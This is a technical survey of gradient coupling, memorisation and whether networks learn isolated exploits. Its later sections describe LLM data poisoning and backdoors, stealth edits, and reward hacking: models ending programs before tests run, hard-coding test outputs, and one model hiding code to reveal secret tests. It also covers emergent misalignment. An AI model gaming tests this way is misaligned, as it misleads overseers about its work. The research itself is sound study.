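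After training on the vermilion text, one model completed a sentence about polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The word also appeared as the colour of sand and of human skin. The effect was much weaker but still present for prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

The score measures relative growth. If the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, but the model would still use the word only once in a thousand times. One prompt with an extreme ratio can also dominate the average. However, Sun and colleagues checked that the keyword appeared more often in generated text when scores were higher.

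Of eight properties measured before training, the keyword's probability in its new context best predicted priming. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in three families of language models: PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also appeared when training included each text only three times, 20 batches apart.

The formula for language models explains part of this pattern. A keyword with a probability of 0.9 gives a prediction gap of only −0.1. But the gap is nearly the same at a probability of 0.01 (−0.99) as at one in a million (−0.999999), so its size can't explain a threshold at 0.001. Perhaps how long the push lasts matters more, since the natural logarithm of the probability must rise by 6.9 to reach certainty from 0.001 and by 13.8 from one in a million.

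Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by checking whether priming increased along with learning of the text over the first five updates. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

Two methods reduced the spread. The first was to rewrite a text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models. The second method was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, but the model still learned the text and was no worse at predicting Wikipedia. Most of the spread therefore wasn't necessary for learning the text.

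These texts are more like isolated exploits than the pictures are, because they teach a model an odd answer in one context. The least expected answers spread the most, as the coupling argument implies. The sentences about sand and skin differed enough from the original that a person would not have changed their answers. Few of the other seven examples in each batch were probably about colours, so little in training would have limited the spread.

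### Training on one problem

The experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not show how training on one problem affects a model's answers to others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score on MATH500.

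Most of this gain came from better formatting, because the untrained model often didn't format its answers as the automatic scorer required. Wang and colleagues estimated that correcting the format would account for all but 8.6 points of the improvement on MATH500.

*Spurious Rewards*, another paper from 2025, casts more doubt on the role of the example. It reports that a larger model from the same family gained 21.4 points on this benchmark when the rewards were random, compared with 29.1 when they were correct. Models from other families often gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training seems to have strengthened behaviors the Qwen models already had.

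An update can affect a very wide range of inputs when it changes something they share. Every problem in the benchmark needs an answer in the right format, so an update that improves the format on one problem also improves it on the others. Learning a trick that depends on the numbers in one problem would not help on the others in this way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exploits that work on many problems than about those that work on only one.

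### Why measured gradient similarities differ

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the gradients for different wordings of the same task. In an example from one of their datasets, the model reads that someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked and chooses whether the cause was a tall person in front or a whispering couple behind. One wording asks for the most plausible cause and another for the best option. The researchers trained two Llama models on batches that contained every wording of each example.

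| Measure | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between two wordings | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Cosine of the least similar pair | 0.294 | 0.286 |
| Share of trained weights with conflicting signs | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Gradient length lost by averaging | 19.7% | 17.5% |

If two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.54, a small gradient step on one wording lowers the loss on the other 54% as much as it lowers the loss on the first. That is a large side effect, but well short of the 100% we would expect if the wording made no difference.

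The share of weights with conflicting signs makes the disagreement look worse than it is. A weight counts as conflicting if any two wordings push it in opposite directions. With seven unrelated gradients, about 98% of weights would conflict by chance. The length lost in averaging is also about what we would expect from the cosine, since the average of five equally long gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.54 is about 20% shorter than each of them.

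The wordings differed most in the early layers. In the larger model, the average cosine rose from about 0.34 in the first block of layers to about 0.61 in the last. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that early layers respond to the wording itself and later layers respond to something more abstract.

Their figures also depend on averaging. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the master's thesis behind these measurements, computes one gradient for each wording over a whole batch of examples. Suppose instead that we compare single examples, whose gradients all have length 1 and a cosine of ρ with one another. If we average them in separate groups of B, the cosine between two groups is

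Bρ / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the average gradients of two groups of 20 examples have a cosine of 0.51, and those of two groups of 100 have a cosine of 0.84. As in Chatterjee's account of training, averaging strengthens what the examples' gradients share relative to what they don't. In the same network, gradients can therefore be almost at right angles when measured on single examples, or on single attempts at a problem, but agree closely when measured on batches. This means a cosine near zero between single examples doesn't show that they have nothing in common.

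Sadrieh also tested whether the sign conflicts matter. For each weight, his method takes the sign with the most support across the wordings and averages only the gradients that agree with it. In two small models, this roughly halved how much answer quality varied with the wording. It had no such advantage in two larger models, where he trained only a small set of added weights. The conflicts therefore seem to make small models less consistent, but he didn't compare the methods on isolated exceptions.

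Different problems can have gradients that point in opposing directions. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, study this with a version of the kernel based on success rates. If p(x) is the probability that a model solves problem x, they define

κ(x, x′) = ∇_w p(x) · ∇_w p(x′)

The two problems interfere when κ is negative.

They use this to explain a puzzle about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so pass@k rises whenever p rises. Yet training a model to improve its average pass@k across problems can lower its average pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt.

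This happens because the two objectives weight problems differently. The pass@k gradient for a problem is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 4, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.004, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets 2.916. The easy problem therefore has very little influence on training for pass@4.

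For example, let a model have two weights, and let the gradients of its success rates be (3, 0) for the easy problem and (−1, 1) for the hard one. Their inner product is −3. A step of 0.01 along the average pass@4 gradient has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy problem | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Success on the hard problem | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Average pass@1 | 50.0% | 49.3% |
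| Average pass@4 | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Barakat and colleagues prove that such a conflict arises when the gradients of the problems with large weights, on balance, oppose the average pass@1 gradient. They illustrate it with language models trained on mathematics and programming. Interference in their sense can't dominate everywhere, because the average of κ over all pairs of problems, including each problem paired with itself, is the squared length of the average gradient, which is never negative.

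The two analyses are compatible, because rewordings of one task are almost the same apart from their wording, while different problems may need conflicting changes. The measures also differ, since Barakat and colleagues use success rates and the 0.54 comes from the loss on given answers. Neither number measures how much an update made for a mathematics problem changes the answer to a question in another subject, such as medicine.

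### Transfer through unrelated data

An update sometimes changes a behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, without the instruction, on these lists. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

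They also prove a theorem about this kind of transfer, and the kernel formula gives a simple version of it. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, w. The teacher takes a small gradient step t that raises its output on an input o, such as a score for owls. The student then trains to copy the teacher's output on an unrelated input z. To first order, the teacher's output on z has changed by ∇_w f(z; w) · t. With half the squared error as the loss, the student's first step is

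student's step = η · [∇_w f(z; w) · t] · ∇_w f(z; w)

Its inner product with the teacher's step is

η · [∇_w f(z; w) · t]²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. Because t points in the direction that raises the owl score, the student's step either raises that score too or, to first order, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the gradient of the owl score is (1, 1, 0) and the teacher's step is (0.1, 0.1, 0), which raises its owl score by 0.2. If the gradient of the teacher's output on the list of numbers is (1, −0.5, 2), the step raises that output by 0.05. With η = 1, the student's step is (0.05, −0.025, 0.1), which raises its own owl score by 0.025, an eighth of the teacher's gain.

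The kernel between owls and numbers is 0.5 in this example, but the transfer requires only that it is not zero. If it were negative, the teacher's step would have lowered its output on the numbers. The student would then lower its own output to match, and with a negative kernel this would raise its owl score.

This argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, its kernel between owls and numbers may have the opposite sign to the teacher's, so copying the numbers could lower its owl score. Over many lists of numbers, the increases and decreases would tend to cancel. Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between models built on different base models.

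The effect also appears in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The teacher network had some extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and a student learned to copy only those outputs on pictures of random noise. The student then classified more than half of real digits correctly, as long as it and the teacher had started from the same weights.

The theorem covers a student that takes a single small step and a teacher that has changed by a small gradient step. In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction and the student trained for many steps, so the theorem doesn't fully explain what happened, though it makes the result less surprising.

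Subliminal learning doesn't show that every update strongly affects every behaviour. Its small side effects add up because the training targets are the outputs of a teacher that is a slightly altered copy of the network, which makes the side effects all go in the same direction. Ordinary training data don't come from such a copy, so there is no general reason for their side effects on a trait like a love of owls to add up.

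### Which inputs are similar to a network

Coupling often follows familiar categories, as the sorting of cats and dogs shows, but the kernel depends on the features that a network uses, and people may not know what these are. A step on one wording of a question gave another wording only about half the benefit, though a person would call the two the same. Training on lists of numbers changed the answers about animals, though a person would see no link between owls and numbers.

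This makes the coupling argument's assumption of large kernels plausible for inputs that the network represents similarly to many training examples. The assumption is most plausible for very unexpected answers, which spread to other questions on the same theme in experiments by Sun and colleagues. It is less plausible for unusual inputs with few similar training examples and, at least for classifiers, late in training.

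None of these studies measured the coupling between an input that carries an exploit and the ordinary training data. A researcher could measure it by computing the kernel between inputs from successful attacks and a sample of training examples.

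## Whether weights can hold an isolated exception, and at what cost

Chatterjee's network learned every shuffled label despite coupling, and larger networks can also store many exceptions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels and trained several standard classifiers on them without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception classifier, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures it got 9.78% right, which is no better than guessing among ten categories.

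With random labels, what a network learns about one picture doesn't help with the next, so every label is an exception. Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this is still a puzzle because networks that could learn only simple functions should have had a high training error on random labels. Instead, the training error was low and the test error was high.

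Penalties on the weights didn't reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. Inception still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with the usual penalties, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to learn random labels on CIFAR-10.

### How a small network can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 pixel values, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of what their Inception had. The network has the form

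f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(a · x − bⱼ, 0)

The d numbers in the vector a give each picture a position on a line. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to its own point bⱼ on that line, and its output rises steadily after that point.

Suppose the pictures sit at 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one unit starting to rise at each whole number. To raise the output for picture 7 by 1, we can add 1 to the output weight of the unit that starts at 6. But this also raises the output for picture 8 by 2, picture 9 by 3 and so on. We can cancel these side effects by subtracting 2 from the output weight of the unit that starts at 7 and adding 1 to the output weight of the unit that starts at 8. Together, the three weight changes affect only the output for picture 7.

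So weights can hold a perfectly isolated exception even when every weight affects many pictures, as long as the changes cancel on all the other pictures. If the pictures were 0.01 apart instead of 1, the three changes would have to be +100, −200 and +100, because each unit would have only a hundredth of the distance in which to rise before the next picture.

### The price of an exception

We can work out this cost exactly for a linear score, f(x) = w · x. Take two inputs, u and o, each of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine between them. We want the smallest weight change D that raises the score of u by 1 and leaves the score of o alone:

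D · u = 1 and D · o = 0

The second condition means that D has to be at right angles to o. The part of u at right angles to o is u − ρo, which has squared length 1 − ρ². The smallest solution points in this direction:

D = (u − ρo) / (1 − ρ²)

length of D = 1 / √(1 − ρ²)

For example, let o be (1, 0) and u be (0.6, 0.8), so that ρ is 0.6. If we didn't care about o, we could use D = u, which has length 1. The smallest change that has the same effect on u but doesn't affect o is D = (0, 1.25), which is 25% longer.

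| Cosine between the two inputs | Smallest weight change, relative to ignoring the neighbour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 |

In the linear scorer with 10,000 weights, raising one input's score by 10 took a weight change 10% as long as the weight vector. Keeping a second input's score fixed at the same time requires a larger change, 11.5% if the cosine similarity between the two inputs is 0.5 and 71% if it is 0.99.

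For a network with many ordinary inputs, the kernel gives the same kind of formula, as long as the weight change is small:

smallest weight change = |change in f(u)| / √S

S = K(u, u) − kᵀ K_oo⁻¹ k

Here k lists the kernel values between u and each ordinary input, and K_oo is the table of kernel values among the ordinary inputs. S is the squared length of the part of u's gradient that no combination of the ordinary inputs' gradients can reproduce. The longer that part is, the smaller the weight change needed to produce the exception. If S is zero, no small weight change can produce the exception without also changing the output on some ordinary input. The weight change needed is also proportional to the size of the exception.

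When the kernel between two inputs is 0.99, S is 0.0199, which is the rate at which the faulty scorer's exploit grew in the earlier example.

One very close neighbour accounts for most of the size of the weight change needed to hold an exception at u. With 99 neighbours that all have a kernel value of 0.99 with u and with each other, that size is about 10, compared with 7.09 for a single such neighbour.

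Many weak overlaps can add up, however. In the linear scorer, two random inputs have a cosine of only about 0.01, but 5,000 random inputs can together reproduce about half of another input's squared length. Making an exception for that input while protecting the outputs on the other 5,000 then takes a weight change 1.41 times as large as it would with no outputs to protect. With 9,900 inputs, the change must be about 10 times as large. With 10,000 independent inputs, the exception is impossible, because they use up all the directions in which the weights can move. Exceptions in a network therefore require the smallest weight changes when it has many more weights than outputs to protect. Inception had 1.6 million weights for 500,000 outputs (ten scores for each of 50,000 pictures).

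The formula keeps scores fixed only for the inputs on the list. In the case with a cosine of 0.99, the weight change that raises the score of u by 1 also raises the score of a third input by 7.09 if that input lies in the same plane as u and o, at right angles to o. A trainer who checked only u and o would wrongly think the exception was isolated.

Zhang and colleagues found that their networks started to fit pictures of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, which is consistent with the formula. They suggest that noise pictures may be easier to label arbitrarily because they lie further apart than photographs from the same category.

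### Narrow spikes

A training label with random error is a small exception, and a network that fits it exactly may get neighbouring inputs wrong. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) ask when a method that fits such labels exactly can still be consistent, meaning that its predictions on new inputs approach the best possible ones as the dataset grows.

When the input dimension stays fixed, very wide ReLU networks that fit the noise in their training data are provably not consistent, meaning they don't converge to the true function as the training set grows. The proof treats a wide network as a fixed kernel and applies to any fit that isn't much more jagged than the smoothest one available.

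With n training inputs, each has roughly 1/n of the input space around it. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label is also wrong over some fixed fraction of that region. Doubling the dataset halves the size of these wrong areas but doubles their number, so the total area where the function is wrong doesn't shrink.

The remedy is to make the damaged regions much narrower. Haas and colleagues add a second kernel to the ordinary one:

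K(x, x′) = K_smooth(x, x′) + r · K_spike(x, x′)

K_spike is 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls almost to zero when they differ even slightly. The number r is small. In our example, where the kernel between two inputs is 0.99, a spike with r = 0.1 raises each input's kernel with itself from 1 to 1.1 and leaves the kernel between them at 0.99. This raises S from 0.0199 to 0.209 and reduces the smallest weight change that isolates an exception of size 1 from 7.09 to 2.19.

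If r shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow fast enough as the dataset grows, the method provably fits every noisy label and is still consistent. The smooth part learns the underlying pattern, and the spikes fit the noise.

A designer can get the same effect in a network by changing the function that each hidden unit applies. In their experiment it was approximately

ReLU(x) + 0.014 · sin(100x + π/4)

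The wave added to the ReLU is tiny, but it oscillates so fast that its slope reaches 1.4, steeper than the ReLU's own slope of 1. Haas and colleagues trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points around a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the noise too smoothly, and its predictions between the points were poor. In the network with the added wave, the waves added up to a sharp spike at each training point and cancelled elsewhere, and its predictions were close to the best possible. When the researchers removed the waves after training but kept the weights, the spikes disappeared and the smooth curve remained.

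So how far an exception spreads depends on the network's design as well as its shared weights. Haas and colleagues don't know how to design such functions for more complicated networks and datasets. The noise can also be harmless without spikes when the number of input entries grows with the dataset, as earlier work on linear models and kernels had shown.

Ordinary training may sometimes produce something similar. Kwag and colleagues report that, in a small controlled setting, groups of outliers with aligned gradients appeared alongside hidden units that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are. Because such a unit is active on few inputs, it could fit the outliers without changing the outputs on most other inputs. The kernel changes as these units develop, so how hard it is to fit an isolated exception at the start of training can be a poor guide to how hard it is at the end.

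### Memorised passages in language models

Language models can repeat some passages from their training data word for word, which makes these passages good candidates for isolated exceptions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied them in Pythia, a family of openly available models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly.

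They compared 32 memorised passages that appear at most five times in the training data with 32 that appear more often, and included similar groups of passages that the model hadn't memorised. For each passage, they calculated the cosine between its gradient and the weight updates that various parts of training would cause. A positive cosine means that the update makes the passage more likely. These cosines are the kind of quantity used in the kernel formula, adapted to the optimiser that trained the models.

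| Passages (Pythia with 1 billion weights) | Cosine with the update from the passage itself | Cosine with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative, increasingly so |
| Memorised, at most five copies | about 0.25 | around zero |
| Not memorised | about 0.18 | around zero |

Other training data kept overwriting the frequently repeated passages, so the model needed many copies to retain them. It could memorise some rare passages from a few copies because updates from other data hardly affected them on average. This is what we would expect if some exceptions take much more training to retain than others.

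But low interference alone doesn't make the model memorise a passage, since the passages it hadn't memorised also had cosines near zero with other data. The memorised passages responded more strongly to their own updates.

By step 10,000, well before training ended, the 1-billion-weight model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its grasp of basic grammar was levelling off at about the same time. It is hard to see the delay we would expect if networks learned exceptions slowly, although these passages are mostly natural English and so less unusual than a random label.

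Eichin and colleagues then set the weights that had contributed most to memorisation to zero. Zeroing about 0.002% of the weights was enough to remove word-for-word recall of all the sampled passages, with little change in the loss on passages the model hadn't memorised. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) also worked. If so few weights support all the passages, they probably share some mechanism for recall and aren't stored entirely separately. The researchers had to simulate the training updates and estimate part of the optimiser's state. They also caution that it remains unclear how removing these weights affects other predictions.

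Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised example has directions in which its own loss bends sharply, but these directions differ from one example to the next. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for 9,999 others would have an average curvature of only 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example. Memorised material should therefore lie mostly in directions with low average curvature over the whole dataset.

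Merullo and colleagues tested this on a language model, OLMo-2 7B, and on image classifiers they had trained with some random labels. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Deleting the flat directions made the model recite much less memorised text, including passages the researchers hadn't targeted.

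It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, although its logical reasoning stayed largely intact. So narrow directions in the weights store more than mistakes, and a model needs many of them for ordinary knowledge. A training method that prevented all exceptions would probably be bad.

A model that recites a passage may not have stored it as an exception. In an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 passages that a language model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model still completed a significant fraction of the passages word for word. Some were boilerplate, which a model can often complete from similar texts.

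### Exceptions that someone builds

A person with access to the weights can construct an exception directly, without training. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies such edits, which change a model's response to one chosen prompt. Its main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that some other prompt triggers the edit.

The limit depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features, which are the lists of numbers that represent a prompt at some layer. If x and y are the features of two randomly chosen prompts, the intrinsic dimension is

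n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ)

The angle brackets are an inner product and δ is a threshold. The condition inside the brackets holds when x extends about as far in the direction of y as y does, which makes the two hard to separate with a simple dividing line. The intrinsic dimension is higher when this happens less often. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, with δ at zero, the intrinsic dimension is exactly d. In language models, it is typically much lower than the number of features.

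Sutton and colleagues prove that, for an edit with a fixed trigger,

chance that a random prompt triggers the edit ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

With an intrinsic dimension of 19, at most about one random prompt in a thousand will trigger the edit, and with 39, at most about one in a million. Substituting the definition of intrinsic dimension into the formula shows that this limit is the square root of P, the probability that a random pair of prompts is hard to separate. For example, if P is one in a million, the limit is one in a thousand.

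The theorem concerns prompts drawn at random from some collection, so it doesn't guarantee that the edit will stay inactive on a close rewording of the trigger. But it does show that a language model's weights can hold something very close to an isolated exploit, and that the high-dimensional features that help a model distinguish prompts also make this easier. We therefore can't explain why isolated exploits are rare by saying that shared weights can't hold them.

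### Training data that call for an exception

Training can also produce narrow behaviour with the right data. In a poisoning attack, an adversary adds documents to a model's training data to give it a harmful behaviour. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoor affects every prompt with the trigger, so it is broader than an exception for a single input, but it leaves the model's behaviour on other prompts largely intact.

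Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough whatever the size of the dataset. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of the largest dataset was therefore about 43 times smaller than that of the smallest, yet the poisoning still worked. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

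This may still be consistent with the idea that averaging suppresses exceptions. A poisoned document has a smaller share of the average in a larger dataset, but training on that dataset also takes more steps. If the model sees each document once, and the batch size and step size are the same, the poisoned document adds the same amount to the weights in either case. More clean data could erase the effect afterwards, but only if it includes documents whose gradients oppose the effect, and there may be few of those for an unusual trigger. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments weren't designed to measure the coupling between poisoned and clean documents.

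Another experiment connects exceptions in the weights to input attacks. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) tried to make a trained classifier behave as if it had never been trained on certain pictures. For each of these pictures, they searched for a slightly altered version that the network misclassified. They then fine-tuned the network on the altered pictures, keeping the wrong labels. Adversarial training uses the correct labels instead.

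They tested the method on a ResNet-18 and a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The table shows results for methods that could use no training data except the pictures to be forgotten. The goal is to match a network trained from scratch without those pictures, which still classifies most of them correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on the pictures to forget | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
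| Training from scratch without them | 94.49% | 94.33% |
| Fine-tuning on them and their attacked versions | 94.28% | 91.67% |
| Fine-tuning on them with random wrong labels | 100.00% | 94.45% |
| Raising the loss on them | 4.77% | 5.09% |

The random labels did no damage but were also useless, because the network still got every picture right. Raising the loss on the pictures destroyed the network. This method had no target at which to stop and no other examples to oppose it, a combination that should be harmful under both main explanations for the rarity of exploits. Training on the attacked versions as well came close to the intended behaviour on the pictures to be forgotten and lowered accuracy on the test pictures by less than three percentage points.

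Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a network remained fairly accurate even when they fine-tuned it only on attacked pictures, each with the wrong label the attack had produced. Test accuracy fell considerably more when they put the attack's label on the original picture, a different wrong label on the attacked picture, or the attack's label on a random picture at the same distance from the original, especially when they left out the rest of the training data.

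They argue that these attacked pictures don't contradict what the network has learned, because it already gives them the wrong labels, and that the change stays local because each attacked picture is close to its original. The kernel formula also suggests that the update is small, because the network already favours the wrong label and so the prediction gap is small.

This weakens the experiment as evidence about coupling. The side effects may have been small because attacked pictures have little coupling with ordinary ones, or because the network needed only a small update. Test accuracy also doesn't show exactly on which inputs the outputs changed. A fairer comparison would use updates that change the output on the trained picture by the same amount, and measure how much the outputs change on pictures at various distances from it.

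The attacked versions also reflect weaknesses that different networks share. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, argues from a theoretical bound that the method works better when the network is smooth and when the attacks also fool a network trained without the forgotten pictures. If they do, the wrong label is partly what that second network would have given anyway. The fine-tuning then reinforces a weakness that the data and the type of network tend to produce, which should be easier than creating an arbitrary exception.

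### When the objective doesn't reward the exception

Even when a network has room for an exception and training could find it, the network won't learn it unless the training objective rewards it. Developers can test this by changing what the loss counts. The developers of Apertus, a pair of open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, left some training tokens out of the loss. *Apertus* (2025), their report on the models, describes inserting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, into the training data at various frequencies. Word-for-word recall of these passages stayed at the baseline level no matter how often they appeared.

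Models of this size have the capacity to memorise a few passages, as smaller Pythia models did. Apertus did not learn this exception because reciting a long passage requires getting every token right, and its training objective gave no direct reward for some of the tokens.

Ordinary classifiers probably lack most isolated exploits for the same reason, since an odd answer to a correctly labelled picture raises the training loss.

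When an automatic scorer rewards an odd answer to one prompt, the formula for the required weight change indicates how hard that exploit is to isolate. If the prompt resembles thousands of others that the scorer grades correctly, the weights have to change a lot to separate it from them, and training may stop first. If the prompt is unlike anything else in the training data, a small change is enough, and a large network could probably learn the exploit after enough attempts at that prompt.

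## What happens to an exploit that pays on many inputs

Because of coupling, a weight update that reinforces a trick on one prompt also makes the trick more likely on others. If the trick raises the score on thousands of prompts, each prompt where it works improves the average, so training doesn't need to confine it to particular prompts.

A single weight is enough to show when such a trick wins. Suppose that increasing this weight makes a model use the trick more. The score rises at a rate of 1 on a share p of the training examples, where the trick works, and falls at a rate of c on the rest, where it does harm. The slope of the average score is then

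p − c · (1 − p)

which is positive if p is larger than c / (1 + c). If c is 0.1, training strengthens the trick as long as it works on more than about 9% of the examples. If it works on only one example in 10,000, training strengthens it only if the harm to each of the others is below about 0.0001. A real network has many weights and may also learn to recognise where the trick works, which would remove the harm.

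### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without seeing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. The loss also includes a term for each photograph x,

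‖G(F(x)) − x‖

and a similar one for each map. This term is small if G can recover the photograph from the map that F drew.

The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even though perfect recovery should be impossible because one map fits many photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. In one case, G correctly redrew a pattern of black dots on a white roof that was plain grey on the map. F had learned to store the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and G had learned to use that pattern to restore them.

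Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the maps. Random noise of about three brightness levels in an 8-bit image, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied over several pixels, rather than from one pixel to the next, had little effect, so most of the information was in parts of the map that people can't see.

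The hidden pattern works much like an input attack. The researchers held G fixed and searched for a small change to a map that would make G draw a chosen photograph, and they succeeded from virtually any starting map. F learns to make the same kind of change, but through updates to its weights. Training also changes G's weights, and it made G easier to attack. As training went on, the attacks needed smaller and smaller changes to the map.

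Training produced this exploit because it reduced the loss on every photograph. All the photographs contained details that a map doesn't show, and the discriminators hardly penalised the faint pattern. The pattern differs between pictures, but F uses the same weights to produce it each time. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field and measured how the map changed, but adding that change to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree. Universal perturbations, the input-side counterpart, use one fixed pattern for all images.

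This example is hard to reconcile with the rival view, because the loss trains G to match a photograph rather than to maximize a score. The maps and photographs also look ordinary. A moderate target prevents extreme outputs, but it doesn't prevent an exploit if the loss leaves out something the designers cared about. Here, the loss left out the requirement that a person be able to see the information in the map.

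### Models that cheat on tests

Language models often learn from automatic scorers, and a weakness in one scorer may affect many tasks. Exploiting that weakness is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment that encourages it, with 103 programming problems whose tests are wrong, so correct programs fail. A model can still pass by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The first trick is a single command that works on all 103 problems. The second uses the same method each time but needs different outputs for each problem. No honest solution earns a reward here, so training on other examples doesn't counteract the trick.

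Current models also cheat outside such environments. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

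The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first estimate. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Both tricks depend on details of a particular task, so the model can't simply have memorised them. A general tendency to look for ways around a test is a better explanation, and such a tendency earns reward on many inputs. But METR studied the finished model, so its results don't show which training examples produced the tendency. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat.

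Reward hacking can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became misaligned more broadly, acting against its developers' intentions in other situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour didn't protect it from this wider misalignment.

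### Emergent misalignment

In the best-studied case of such spread, which didn't involve a scorer, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer harmless programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention suggestions of self-harm and racist and sexist views as examples.

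The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in two smaller Qwen models. Other researchers later produced it consistently in models with as few as 500 million weights, by training only a very small set of added weights. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports causes it. Training on some data that seem harmless also causes it, such as answers that express unpopular tastes, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

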